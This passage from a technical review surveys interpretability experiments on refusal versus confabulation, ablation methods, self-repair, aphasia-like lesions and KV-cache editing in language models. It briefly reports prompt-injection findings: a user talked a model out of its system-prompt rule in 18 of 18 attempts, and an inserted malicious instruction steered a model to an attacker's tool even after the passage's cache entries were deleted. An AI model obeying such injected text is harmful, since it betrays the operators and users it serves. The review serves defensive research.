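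When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features on the Batkin question, the model named an apparently random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed those features on the Jordan question, it sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical". Without the chat format, the model did not refuse the Batkin question and said he played pickleball. This suggests that the model already tended to complete the sentence and that later training added the refusal.

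The case studies cover only a few prompts, and Lindsey and colleagues needed high steering strengths to get interesting effects. Activating the "unknown name" features did not make the model refuse the Jordan question. The researchers conclude that they have identified only part of the mechanism.

### Removing a fact but keeping the recognition

Together, these findings suggest how an internal intervention could produce a confident wrong answer. Suppose someone removes the link between Michael Jordan and basketball but leaves the rest of what the model has learned about him. The name would still activate the known-entity features, which would suppress the refusal. The relation would still promote sports in general, so the model might answer "soccer".

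This is an inference, because none of these circuit studies removed a fact that the model had, confirmed that the recognition features were still active, and then counted refusals and wrong answers. The experiments with Batkin did nearly the opposite by adding recognition where the model never had a fact.

The closest match is an error that Claude 3.5 Haiku makes without intervention. Asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model chose a famous deep learning paper that he did not write. It declined to name one by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher. Lindsey and colleagues found that several known-entity and known-answer features were active for Karpathy, and that suppressing them strongly enough made the model refuse. So an unmodified model can make up an answer when it recognizes a name but lacks the relevant fact.

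However, the "known answer" features were weaker for Karpathy than for Jordan. If they partly reflect whether the model has retrieved the fact, removing the fact would weaken them too, and the refusal might return. The location of the damage could also matter. Damage to the later heads that extract one fact would leave recognition of the person in place, while damage to the early layers that gather facts about the person might remove that recognition too and so favour a refusal.

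In current models too, recognition does not reliably indicate knowledge. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna claimed to recognise 14% to 20% of invented names as specific people. In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026), by contrast, the activations of the Polish Bielik models separated familiar from unfamiliar entities almost perfectly, but only two of the models' 2,520 answers were "I don't know". A modified model may therefore answer even when its activations indicate that a name is unfamiliar.

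### When answering is the default

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) challenges the idea that models in general refuse by default. Kazei built ConfabQA, a set of 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema that covers well-known facts, obscure facts, and events after the models' training data end. Qwen3-1.7B answered 235 questions correctly, refused 147 and got 402 wrong. It refused only questions about the later events, and got 156 of the older questions wrong without refusing any. The model seems to refuse because a question mentions a recent date rather than because the model lacks the answer.

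Kazei trained a simple classifier on the model's activations to distinguish upcoming refusals from upcoming wrong answers. Kazei then used the classifier's direction as a steering vector, adding it once, just before the first word of the reply. The table gives the results for 30 questions of each kind. The added vector was about 1.2 times as long as the typical activation when steering away from refusal, and about 0.9 times as long when steering towards it.

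| Reply without steering | Pushed away from refusal | Pushed towards refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 10% refused | 97% opened like a refusal, 30% refused |
| Refusal | 77% gave a wrong answer, 17% refused | 100% refused |
| Correct answer | 93% still correct | 63% opened like a refusal, 57% still correct |

The typical opening was "As", the first word of "As of my knowledge cutoff". Stronger steering made all 30 wrong answers begin with "As", but still only 30% became refusals. In the other cases, the model finished the sentence differently. For example, before steering it said that Luis Llosa directed the film *Emilia Perez*, and after steering it said that as of 2024 the film was directed by Miguel Ángel Martínez. The actual director is Jacques Audiard.

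Kazei got nearly the same result without changing the activations. Forcing the reply to begin with "As" produced refusals in 11 of 30 cases, and forcing "No" produced them in 27%. So even when a refusal's first token outscores every name, as in the earlier softmax example, this model can still give an answer in the tokens that follow. Suppressing refusals didn't uncover hidden knowledge, since most of the resulting answers were wrong.

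The other models behaved differently. Steering turned 87% of Gemma 2 2B's wrong answers into refusals, but only when the steering vector was about six times as long as the model's typical activation. Vectors shorter than the activation converted 30% to 40%, compared with 3% to 20% for random directions. Without steering, Llama 3.2 3B refused 97.5% of the recent questions it couldn't answer correctly, which left only 12 wrong answers to steer.

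Kazei concludes that Qwen3-1.7B answers by default and that refusal is a special state, the reverse of Claude 3.5 Haiku, where refusal is the default. A search of 32,768 features found several linked to refusal but none that marked a fabricated answer. This is weak evidence that no such feature exists, because the autoencoder captured only about half of the variation in the activations. Llama seems closer to Claude, and Kazei suspects that later training explains the difference. Meta trained Llama 3 to refuse questions it had been answering confidently and wrongly, while the published reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe no similar training.

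The study has several weaknesses. The largest model has 4 billion parameters, each steering condition has only 30 questions, and Qwen3-1.7B graded the answers, including its own. A second grader with web access substantially agreed with it but was stricter. Kazei had not checked the reference answers systematically, and an automated audit of 400 of them flagged 22 as wrong or based on a false premise.

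If Kazei is right about the default, the recognition step matters less in a model like Qwen3-1.7B. Removing an older fact would probably produce a wrong answer whether or not the model still recognised the name, because it rarely refuses such questions anyway. In a model like Claude 3.5 Haiku, the same removal could produce either a wrong answer or a refusal, depending on how much recognition survives. A developer could change that by training the model how to respond when a fact is missing. *LLM Ghostbusters* (2026) describes how cautious unlearning led to new fabrications in work by Tan and colleagues, who added refusal to the training objective so that the model would say it was unsure.

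## Ablation experiments

A researcher who ablates a component has to choose what replaces its output. This choice affects how much damage the ablation seems to do, and sometimes whether the model can still do the task.

### What replaces the missing output

Li and Janson compared replacement methods on GPT-2-small. They used prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model completes with "John".

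| Method | What later layers receive | Possible side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Zeros | The head may never have output anything like this in training. |
| Mean ablation | The head's average output over many prompts | A blend of many names may match no real prompt. |
| Resample ablation | The head's output on another, randomly chosen prompt | Later layers may act as if the prompt were about Tom and Alice. |
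| Counterfactual ablation | The head's output on the same sentence with other names | The replacement may keep some information about the original prompt. |
| Optimal ablation | The constant vector that does the least damage on average | Even this vector may tell later layers something false. |

All of these methods except counterfactual ablation use a replacement that doesn't depend on the prompt, so they all delete everything the head had contributed about the prompt. If one of them does more damage than another, the extra damage must come from spoofing, where the inserted value passes false information to later layers.

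Li and Janson turn this into a measurement. For a model M and a component A, they define the ablation loss gap as

Δ = average over prompts x of L(M_A(x), M(x))

where M(x) is the original model's prediction, M_A(x) is the prediction with A ablated, and L is a loss that grows as the two move apart. The comparison is with the original prediction, whether or not that was correct. No prompt-independent replacement can have a smaller Δ than the best constant. Resampling, for instance, amounts to drawing a constant at random, and the average over many constants can't beat the best one. The difference between a method's Δ and the optimal Δ is therefore entirely spoofing.

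For the median component, the optimal Δ was 11% of the Δ for zero ablation, 17.7% of that for resampling and 33.0% of that for mean ablation. So spoofing made up about 89% of the measured effect for zero ablation, 82% for resampling and 67% for mean ablation. These are lower bounds, since the best constant may also cause a little spoofing. The choice of ablation method also changes which components look important. The correlation with counterfactual ablation's ranking of components was 0.91 for optimal ablation and 0.59 for zero ablation.

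Δ measures how far the prediction moved but not which token ranked first, so it can't show whether "John" was replaced by "Mary" or by something that isn't a name.

### Circuit findings that change with the method

Researchers often test a proposed circuit by ablating everything outside it and checking whether the circuit alone can still do the task. In 2026, several papers repeated these tests with different replacement values.

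*Circuit Condensation* (2026) normally replaces each ablated connection's value with the one from an altered prompt. When it used averages instead, its circuits for completing a computer function's documentation scored zero in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, while one in Llama-3.2-1B still scored 0.92. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that circuits did slightly better on the group of inputs they came from than on other groups. This advantage was statistically significant in every model under resampling but in none under mean ablation, and it vanished or reversed under zero ablation. The paper attributes it to the resampled activations, not to real specialisation. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) measures how results depend on the ablation method by testing the same set of heads under removal and two kinds of replacement.

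Some conclusions do hold across ablation methods. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits for six tasks, including addition and science questions, in five models. Circuits made of attention heads and feedforward blocks were not very specific to their tasks under either zero or mean ablation. Ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating the other tasks' circuits did, and by 5.4 points more when the circuits were found with a second method. Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific.

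If a model gives a wrong sum after someone ablates "the addition circuit", the cause may be general damage rather than the loss of anything specific to addition. Li and Subramani's method finds the ablated model's most probable token for every question, which is half of what a runner-up test needs, but they use that token only to mark the answer right or wrong.

*Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) found that results varied more under zero ablation than under mean ablation. In one Llama model, switching off all but a certain set of heads preserved much of the accuracy, yet switching off only that set did comparatively little harm. One explanation the paper suggests is redundancy, in which other heads could do the same work.

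### When other components compensate

Ablating one component sometimes changes what others do. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied this in a 7-billion-parameter Google DeepMind model, using 1,209 factual prompts such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. The researchers measured how much each attention layer directly added to the logit of the model's top token. Then they replaced the layer's output with its outputs on 15 other prompts and measured how far the logit fell.

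For most prompts and layers, ablating a layer lowered the top token's logit by less than the layer had added, even though ablation can also disrupt later layers. Changes in later layers made up the difference. A later attention layer often added more than before; in one example, ablating layer 18 increased the contribution of layer 20. Late feedforward layers, which normally lower this logit, also lowered it less. These effects were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit.

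Suppose a layer adds 4 to the logit of "Paris" in the earlier example, where Paris leads Lyon by 2.89. Without compensation, removing the layer would change the answer to "Lyon". If compensation restores 70% of the loss, the Paris logit falls by only 1.2 and the model still answers "Paris", assuming Lyon's logit stays the same. McGrath and colleagues tracked only the original top token, so their results don't show whether compensation also raises the runner-up.

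A correct answer after ablation doesn't show that the component was idle. It may have supplied much of the answer in the unmodified model, with a backup taking over only after the ablation. Or later layers may have been cancelling its output, so that ablating it also removes the cancellation and leaves the total about the same. Researchers can distinguish these cases from an idle component by measuring what the component adds in the unmodified model, or by ablating its possible backups along with it.

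*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) shows why ablating one head at a time misses the backups. On the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2-small, ranking heads by the effect of ablating each one alone identified backup heads with an AUC of 0.60 to 0.75, depending on the replacement value. Ablating heads jointly raised the AUC to 0.94 to 0.97 across all four replacement values tested. These figures measure how well each method finds backup heads, not how much of the answer those heads restore.

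It is unclear why models repair themselves. An earlier explanation was dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of the network, but McGrath and colleagues' model was trained without it. Self-repair is a problem for someone trying to delete a fact because the model may keep giving the right answer with a smaller lead over other answers, and a further small change could then make it give a wrong one.

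### Removing a country or a relation

In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) ablated groups of features, a narrower target than a head or a layer. They used sparse autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B to group features that were active together, and identified groups for particular countries and for relations such as "capital city". They then set one group to zero and tested the model on prompts that gave three examples of countries and their capitals before asking for the capital of China or Nigeria.

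| Question and ablated group | Top tokens before | Top tokens after | New top token |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's capital, "China" removed | Beijing 97%, Be 0.38%, Peking 0.35%, Shanghai 0.23% | Madrid 39%, Warsaw 10%, Rome 9.5% | Another capital |
| China's capital, "capital city" removed | As above | the 12%, China 6.7%, Beijing 6.4% | Neither a capital nor the runner-up |
| Nigeria's capital, "Nigeria" removed | Abuja 85%, Lagos 11% | New 7.7%, Islamabad 7.3%, Kathmandu 6.0% | Probably the start of "New Delhi" |
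| Nigeria's capital, "capital city" removed | As above | Lagos 17%, the 12%, Nigeria 7.1% | The old runner-up |

After the country was removed, the model still favoured capitals, as the additive account of recall predicts. But the new answer was not the old runner-up, Shanghai, which dropped out of the top five. This ranking excludes "Be" and "Peking", which are probably other ways of giving the original answer, Beijing. If the ablation had lowered only Beijing's logit, every other probability would have grown by a factor of about 33, but Madrid's, which started below 0.11%, grew more than 350-fold. The model doesn't seem to have one default capital, since the leading replacements were European for China and Asian for Nigeria.

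Removing the relation gave less consistent results. On the Nigeria question, the model answered "Lagos", as one might expect if it still represented Nigeria but no longer represented the idea of a capital. But on the China question, the same intervention made "the" the top prediction.

Deng and colleagues show eight more cases, which involve translating words into Spanish and capitalising verbs. When they removed the features for "love" from a translation prompt, the top token was a quotation mark. When they removed the features for Spanish, the model repeated the English word. In three of all twelve cases, the token that had ranked second before the ablation moved to first. This happened once with Lagos and twice when the model repeated a verb in lower case instead of capitalising it.

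We can't tell from these cases how often substitution happens in general. The researchers chose the country and relation groups partly because removing them shifted the predictions as expected, for example towards other capitals. The table also covers only the next token, not a finished reply. A monitor that tracks token probabilities might well flag the twelve new top tokens, since none had a probability above 42% and several were below 10%.

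The model was more confident when Deng and colleagues deliberately inserted false information. They removed China's features and amplified Nigeria's, then asked for China's language. The model gave "English" a probability of 71%, followed by tokens for Yoruba, probably Hausa, and Igbo, all of which are also spoken in Nigeria. Across the country questions, such swaps produced the other country's answer 96% of the time. The prompts differed from those in the table, so the percentages aren't directly comparable, but the contrast suggests that inserting false information produces confident errors more readily than deletion does.

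### Lesions that imitate language impairments

Ablating many components at once can damage a model's ability to write sentences. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) looked for sets of attention heads whose removal makes a model write like a person with aphasia, a language impairment that usually follows a stroke. Eleven models with 0.8 to 13 billion parameters retold *Cinderella* and explained how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. The search zeroed more and more heads until a classifier rated the text as aphasic, then restored any heads whose removal wasn't needed for that rating. The researchers trained the classifier on transcripts of people with and without aphasia and gave it a separate category for garbled machine text.

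The search succeeded in 54 of 66 combinations of model, task and type of aphasia, and produced garbled text in the other 12. With 101 of its 1,600 attention heads turned off, Llama-2-13B-chat's output for the story was "to tell a tale of Ct.. to tell me." It still answered yes when asked whether it knew *Cinderella*. Other lesioned models produced longer, smoother text with almost no content. Neither kind of output counts as a substitute answer here, because even a reader who doesn't know the story can see that something is wrong.

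The study also has a fluency check that doesn't depend on the classifier. An answer passes if it doesn't loop and at least 80% of its characters belong to English dictionary words. All 54 answers from the intact models passed. For the lesioned answers, the study reports only the looping results, and only for the seven older models. All 38 successful lesions on those models passed. The 38 exclude four searches on the same models that ended in garbled text. A penalty on repeated tokens probably prevented some loops, since several of the intact models looped without it.

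To try to reverse the lesions, the researchers took the direction in the residual stream that separates aphasic from healthy transcripts and removed it from the lesioned models. This ended the aphasia-like answer in 53 of 54 cases, but removing each of three random directions did so in 50 or 51. Such experiments need random controls because, without them, the first result would look like strong evidence that the direction controls the impairment.

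| Direction removed | Answers no longer aphasia-like | Of these, passed the fluency check |
|---|---|---|
| Aphasia direction | 53 of 54 | 18 of 53 |
| Random directions | 151 of 162 | 111 of 151 |

None of these removals restored the intact model's answer. Only 34 of the 151 answers after random removals were both fluent and classified as resembling healthy speech, compared with none after removal of the aphasia direction.

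Partial repair could also make the text worse. Restoring a single head's normal output while the model read the prompt ended the aphasia-like answer for a median of 83% of the heads in a lesion, but the classifier labeled 80% of the resulting texts garbled. The restored output may have clashed with the output of the heads that were still damaged, which would be the incoherent kind of spoofing that Li and Janson describe.

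The lesions also damaged answers to unrelated questions. In the two Llama-2 models, accuracy on multiple-choice world history questions fell from about 70% to between 20% and 27%, compared with 25% for guessing. The test uses only the logits of the four answer letters, so it doesn't show whether the models could still write a sentence.

### Which ablations break the text

The effect of an ablation seems to depend more on what it removes than on how much. In *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026), models with random damage to 2% of their units mostly still gave a sensible reply to "How are you today?" When the damaged 2% were instead units linked to a type of aphasia, the replies were repetitive, minimal or off-topic. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) found a similar difference in Gemma-3-1B. A targeted lesion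 of the weights that compute attention keys cut the average answer to about a tenth of its normal length, while a random lesion of the same size left the length unchanged.

A small targeted ablation can also leave the model's text coherent. Li, Davies and Nadeau (2023), in *Circuit Breaking*, zeroed 12 of the 11,611 connections between components in GPT-2-small to make it less offensive. On the prompts that had drawn the most toxic replies, the average toxicity score fell from 0.94 to 0.57. The model's loss on ordinary web text rose only from 4.264 to 4.280. Gradient ascent almost eliminated toxic output but raised that loss to 15.3, worse than the roughly 10.8 a model would get by giving every token the same probability.

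Whether damage produces a substitute answer or broken text may depend on which layers are damaged. *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (2026) damaged a model that names pictures and found the same kinds of error that stroke survivors make. According to the summary in *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models*, damage to early layers stopped the model from responding, damage to middle layers caused errors of meaning, and damage to late layers caused invented words. An error of meaning, such as "fork" for a picture of a spoon, is a substitute answer. But the study compared the model's errors with those of patients, not with the intact model's second choices, so it doesn't show whether "fork" was that model's second choice. Of the ablation experiments described here, only the one by Deng and colleagues allows that comparison, through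 its token lists.

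## Cache editing experiments

Cache entries are easier to interpret than attention heads because each entry belongs to a particular token, whereas a researcher who ablates a head rarely knows exactly what information it carried. The researcher can remove the cache entries for a sentence and then ask the model about that sentence. For comparison, the researcher can delete the sentence from the text and see how the model answers when it has never read it.

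In these experiments, edited models gave substitute, stale or incomplete answers, or looped endlessly. The outcome depended largely on what the edit left behind, especially in the cache entries of later tokens.

### Five ways to edit a cache

An attention head outputs a weighted sum of the stored value vectors, so an edit can change the weights, the values or both. Suppose a user has mentioned their dog's name and the model is about to repeat it. One head puts a weight of 0.6 on the name and a total of 0.4 on everything else.

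| Operation | What the program does | Effect on the head |
|---|---|---|
| Evicting | Deletes the name's key and value | The other tokens share the full weight of 1. |
| Masking | Sets the weight on the name to zero but keeps its entries in memory | The same, and the program can undo it later. |
| Scaling | Multiplies the name's value vector by a small number | The name keeps its weight of 0.6 but contributes little. The rest still has 0.4. |
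| Overwriting | Puts other keys and values in the same place | The head takes in something else, such as another name. |
| Recomputing | Changes the text and runs the model again on everything after the change | The head works from a cache that never held the name. |

Only recomputing the cache entries of later tokens clears traces of the name from them. This is slow when a long text follows the edit, so developers look for methods that need less computation. Scaling is among those that need the least because it does not change the attention weights.

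### Turning down old messages

The most direct test of the next-best-guess claim is *Turn the knob. Watch the fact go*, a 2026 web project by a single developer. The developer had written a rule into the system prompt of a working product, and a user talked the model out of following it in all 18 attempts. A new preprint proposed scaling down the value vectors of the text that conflicts with such a rule. The developer tried this on ten open models from six families, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

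In each test conversation, older user messages contained an outdated rule and a fact, such as an order number or the time of a flight. The edit reduced the influence of every message older than the latest change to the system prompt, so it affected the fact as well as the outdated rule. The developer stopped the original and edited models in the same sentence, at the point where the fact belonged, and recorded the probabilities of the next word.

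| Suppression setting | True word no longer ranked first | Current rule beats the outdated one |
|---|---|---|
| Off | 0% | 13% |
| 0.50 | 2% | 45% |
| 0.65 | 11% | 54% |
| 0.75 | 29% | 58% |
| 0.85 | 56% | 60% |
| 0.90 | 68% | 60% |
| 0.95 | 77% | 61% |

The figures pool all ten models. Each number in the middle column is based on 350 readings, and each number in the right column on 360 answers. The weakest setting produced most of the benefit, while most of the damage appeared at stronger settings. Multiplying the system prompt's values by four had no effect on its own. Combined with the 0.50 setting, it raised the share of answers that followed the current rule to 63%, with 4% of facts lost.

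A model's answer can still be right when the expected word is no longer its top prediction at one fixed point, because a model writing freely may phrase the sentence differently. But recall of the facts also fell sharply, to 11% for Llama-3.1-8B, 6% for Qwen3-4B and zero for Qwen2.5-1.5B at the strongest setting.

The developer then marked the message containing the fact as one step newer, which put it outside the edited stretch without changing its words or its place in the conversation. Recall rose to 100%, 100% and 94% in the three models. The facts had therefore disappeared because they were in the stretch that the edit turned down, not because the edit had damaged the models' general ability to recall facts.

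The method is meant to edit only the attention heads where the old text outweighs the system prompt, leaving most heads unchanged. On Llama-3.1-8B, it selected 96% of them. The developer points out that it edits a group of four heads if any one of them qualifies, so even if each head had a random 50% chance of qualifying, it would select 1 − 0.5⁴, or 93.75%. With a threshold high enough to select only clearly lopsided heads, every fact was preserved, but the model followed the outdated rule 32 times out of 36.

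### What took the true word's place

The developer explains the wrong answers by taking the next-best-guess claim literally, saying that the true word becomes less likely and the model outputs the next most likely word instead. In the page's example, a dog's name changes from "Bagr" to "Bagel". An invented order number such as 4412-B is even harder to spot, since it looks like any other order number.

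In the readings, the true word's probability fell by as much as six orders of magnitude. Some of the words that replaced it had started at about one in a hundred billion. They may still have been runners-up, because a model that is copying a word from the conversation can be almost certain of it, which leaves even the second-ranked word with a tiny share of the probability.

One measurement contradicts the literal claim. At the point where Qwen3-4B should have given the order number, the edited model ranked the end-of-message token first. The unedited model had ranked that token 36,931st, so the edit must have changed many logits besides the true word's. This measurement was taken at a fixed point in the text, and when Qwen3-4B generated text freely, it always wrote a reply.

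The developer doesn't report how often the original runner-up took over, so the project supports the claim with examples rather than a rate. "Bagel" also has another possible explanation. If the model splits the name into "Bag" and "r", the edit may have preserved only "Bag", and the model may then have completed it as a more common word.

Some edited models failed more visibly. Llama-3.1-8B sometimes gave the right answer and then never stopped checking it against itself. This happened in 15 of its 756 answers, in two answers from one other model, and in none from the remaining eight models. Qwen2.5-7B, which had a rule about capital letters, switched to French.

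The project also automatically checked each answer for the user's fact and for the current rule. The developer found many answers that passed both checks and were still wrong. All the conversations were artificial, and the developer calls the project a stress test of one intervention.

### A stronger preference for the right answer

Developers often edit a cache because a fact has changed. *Positions Are Not Facts* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the outdated record also contains something the new answer needs. For example, one record gives a duration of 12 hours, and a later record changes the number to 18, with an instruction to use the earlier unit, so the correct answer is 18 hours. Masking the whole old record hides both the outdated number and the word "hours".

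The researchers asked eight models 60 such questions each. They measured how strongly each model preferred the new answer to the old one:

m = ln p(new answer) − ln p(old answer)

Masking the old record raised m in all eight models, by 7 to 23 on average compared with masking a neutral passage of the same length. An increase of 7 multiplies the odds in favour of the new answer by about 1,100. But six of the models gave fewer complete answers than before.

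| Model | Complete answers, whole record masked | Complete answers, only the old number masked | Failures when the whole record was masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 23 of 60 | 60 of 60 | 37 with no unit or just "units" |
| Qwen3-8B | 44 | 60 | 16 with no unit or just "units" |
| Qwen3-32B | 36 | 60 | 24 with no unit or just "units" |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 60 | 60 | None |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 55 | 60 | 5 with the wrong unit |
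| Llama-3.1-70B | 60 | 60 | None |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 3 | 60 | 57 that ran to the length limit |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0 | 60 | 60 that ran to the length limit |

With the full cache, every model gave 59 or 60 complete answers. The preference score rose despite the failures because it compares only the correct answer and the old one. In Qwen3-4B, masking cut the probability of the correct answer by a factor of about 45 and that of the old answer by a factor of about 2.5 million. This made the correct answer more likely relative to the old one, but a third answer, which omitted the unit, became more likely than either.

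Of these failures, only Llama-3.2-3B's five wrong units were clearly substitute answers. The Qwen models mostly gave partial answers, which a reader might recognize as incomplete or might complete without thinking. In 103 of their 117 failures, the Gemma models gave the complete correct answer within the first few words and then kept writing until they reached the 256-token limit.

Masking only the old number gave 60 complete answers in every model, which shows that the missing unit caused the failures. The two models that handled the wider mask may have recovered the unit from other sources. Each quantity in the test always had the same unit, so a model could predict the unit from the question. Qwen3.8-27B also has 48 layers that keep a running summary of the text instead of separate entries for each token, and the mask did not affect those layers.

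The researchers then tested whether a fall in the correct answer's probability could warn of a failure. In the four Qwen and Llama models that lost answers, this fall distinguished lost answers from intact ones with an AUC of 0.89 to 0.98. The researchers also set a threshold for each model using the other seven. These thresholds caught 86 of the 95 answers with a missing or wrong unit, but only 1 of the 103 answers that were right but didn't stop. They also flagged 115 of 280 intact answers. Measuring the fall requires knowing the correct answer, so a tester who knows it can use this warning, but a run-time monitor usually can't.

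A lenient grader can miss such losses as well. Qwen3-32B answered 92 open questions about passages from books. When the grader compared each answer with the source text, masking earlier passages lowered the number of complete answers from 51 to 42. When the grader compared the same answers with a short reference answer instead, masking raised the score by 2.2 percentage points. The short references left out details that the questions had asked for.

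### Deleting the old record and starting again

Zhou and colleagues also tested recomputing, using 600 sets of records with invented updates. In one set, Mike Mignola, who works for Dark Horse Comics, created the comic-book character Abe Sapien. An update changes the creator to Andrew Stanton, who works for Pixar. The question "Who employs the creator?" then has two correct answers, Pixar for the current records and Dark Horse Comics for the earlier ones.

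Deleting the old records and recomputing gave the best results on questions about the current records. Qwen3-32B, for instance, answered 92.8% of them correctly, compared with 83.2% after masking and 81.8% with the full cache. Accuracy was poor on questions about the earlier records, although each explicitly referred to the time before the updates.

| Model | Full cache | Old records masked | Old records deleted, rest recomputed | Gave the current answer instead, after recomputing |
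|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 88.2% | 74.0% | 33.5% | 40.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 85.8% | 80.2% | 60.0% | 9.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.0% | 82.3% | 41.3% | 30.0% |

The right-hand column shows substitute answers. Once the record about Mignola is gone, Stanton is the only creator left in the text, so "Pixar" is a sensible guess from the remaining evidence. Although fluent and specific, it is the wrong answer to a question about the past. In the two Qwen models, such answers made up more than half of all failures after recomputing. With the full cache, the same models confused the two answers in 12 and 0 of 600 cases.

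The averaging argument predicts this pattern. The researchers did not record the original rankings for these questions, so it is unknown whether the current answer had been the runner-up. The models had lost the link between the company and the question, even though the earlier answer, the name of the right company, still appeared somewhere in the remaining text in 520 of the 600 cases. Almost all of the extra losses from recomputing occurred in those 520 cases.

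Masking preserved much more of the past because it left the later entries unchanged. To check this, the researchers rebuilt the later entries without moving them, and accuracy on historical questions fell by 20 to 41 points. Moving the existing entries closer together without rebuilding them changed accuracy by at most 1.2 points. The later entries had evidently kept information from records that the model could no longer access directly.

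### Why a model can act on a value that is gone

Traces in later cache entries can also make a wrong answer persist. In *Models Take Notes at Prefill*, Li (2026) gave models a rule that they may cancel an order only if its status is pending. The cache initially held a pending order. When Li overwrote only the keys and values of the status so that they corresponded to "shipped", the models still decided to cancel.

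Li measured how far each edit moved the decision, on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means the same result as processing the new text from scratch. Overwriting the status alone scored −0.03 in Llama-3.1-8B, 0.005 in Gemma-2-9B and 0.14 in Mistral-7B. Recomputing everything after the status scored 1. Overwriting the status alone had little effect because the models had already computed what to do while processing the prompt. They had stored the conclusion in the entries of later tokens, especially punctuation and line breaks, and the decision depended on those entries.

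Cancelling the shipped order is a stale answer. A substitute answer would be a new guess by a model that no longer had the status. With only two possible decisions, the reply alone can't show which of these happened, but several of Li's other experiments can:

- Li kept the status identical and changed one word of the rule, which reversed the correct decision. Copying the later entries from this version into the original cache reversed the model's decision almost completely. Copying the changed word's own entries had no effect. The later entries therefore held the conclusion and not just a copy of the status.
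- Copying only the eight most influential later positions had 74% to 79% of the full effect in three models. Copying eight random positions had at most 3.5%.
- When Li inserted later entries that held the wrong conclusion into a consistent cache, the models followed them and ignored the status in front of them.

A guess would not track the old conclusion in this way.

When Qwen3-8B reasoned step by step in writing before deciding, overwriting the status alone was enough, and the score rose from 0 to 1. The reasoning apparently made the model consult the status again. Reasoning helped other models less. Adding a line with the new status at the end of the prompt also worked, with or without reasoning. Forcefully telling the model to disregard its earlier conclusion made the correction somewhat less reliable.

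Zhou and colleagues found a milder version of this effect. They added a note that repeated information from an old record, then masked the record but not the note. Llama-3.1-70B gave the current answer in 46 of 50 cases, and in all 50 once they masked the note too. Four other models gave the current answer every time with only the record masked. A later record in the test stated the new value in plain text, which may be why the note had little effect.

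Traces can preserve details as well as conclusions. In a test with long lists of numbered facts, Gemma 4 26B-A4B quoted an outdated fact, including its number and old value, in 242 of 373 answers. Masking the outdated facts reduced this to 96 answers, and only recomputing stopped it completely.

### Erasing a passage without recomputing

If later cache entries retain information from a harmful passage, deleting the passage from the cache won't reliably remove its effects. In *KVEraser*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how often deletion fails. They started with 822 questions about long documents that Qwen3-8B answered correctly, inserted a misleading passage that made it answer wrongly, and then tried to remove the passage from the cache.

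Their own method trains a small add-on to the model. The add-on replaces the passage's entries with new ones meant to counteract the traces in the rest of the cache. The table compares it with two simpler approaches.

| Method | Wrong answers out of 822 | Taken from the deleted passage | Part of the right answer | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the model to ignore the passage | 625 | 62.1% | 16.5% | 21.4% |
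| Delete its entries and close the gap | 329 | 51.1% | 24.0% | 24.9% |
| Replace its entries with trained ones | 94 | 48.9% | 25.5% | 25.5% |

About half the errors after plain deletion were stale answers, taken from a passage that was no longer in the cache. The researchers classed another quarter as "other", which is where any substitute answers would be, but did not sort that group further. Recomputing gave more correct answers than any of these methods but took about three to four times as long as the trained method.

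The mix of errors was similar when the inserted text was a malicious instruction to use the wrong software tool. After plain deletion, the model chose wrongly in 72 of 100 cases. It picked the attacker's tool in 53 of them, another real tool in 16, and a tool that didn't exist in 3. The trained method failed 14 times, and the model picked the attacker's tool each time.

In a simpler test, two sentences in a long text gave different "magic numbers" for the same keyword, and the researchers deleted the earlier sentence's cache entries. The model often gave the remaining number correctly but added others that matched neither sentence. Later entries may still have indicated that there had been another number, without preserving what it was. In Llama-3.1-8B, plain deletion produced the exact answer at most 3% of the time, while recomputing and the trained method always did.

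### Edits that produce loops

Some cache edits cause obvious breakdowns. *Protection Is (Nearly) All You Need* (Garcia, 2026) compared seven ways of choosing which cache entries to evict, from random selection to methods based on attention. The test used 162 questions about passages of up to 1,920 tokens, and the main setting kept cache entries for only 256 of those tokens. Answers were scored by word overlap with the correct ones. Qwen2.5-3B scored 0.315 with the full cache and no more than 0.038 with any of the seven methods.

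Most of these answers were visibly broken rather than plausibly mistaken. With the simplest method, which drops the least recently used entries, an average of 95.3% of the four-token sequences in Qwen2.5-3B's replies were repetitions, and nearly every reply ran to the length limit. Garcia then protected the start and end of the prompt, reserving a tenth of the available space for each. Repetition fell to 0.1% and the score rose to 0.282. Even random eviction reached 0.250 with this protection.

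The protected tokens include the system instruction, the end of the question, and the markers that separate the user's message from the model's reply. Without them, the cache holds parts of the passage but not the task. Increasing the unprotected cache from 256 to 512 tokens kept more of the passage, but the score stayed near zero.

Unprotected eviction produced a repetition rate of 50.7% in Phi-3.5 but only 14.8% in Qwen2.5-7B, although almost all of both models' answers were wrong. Many of Qwen2.5-7B's failures must therefore have taken another form. Garcia did not classify them, so they may include fluent wrong answers as well as irrelevant text.

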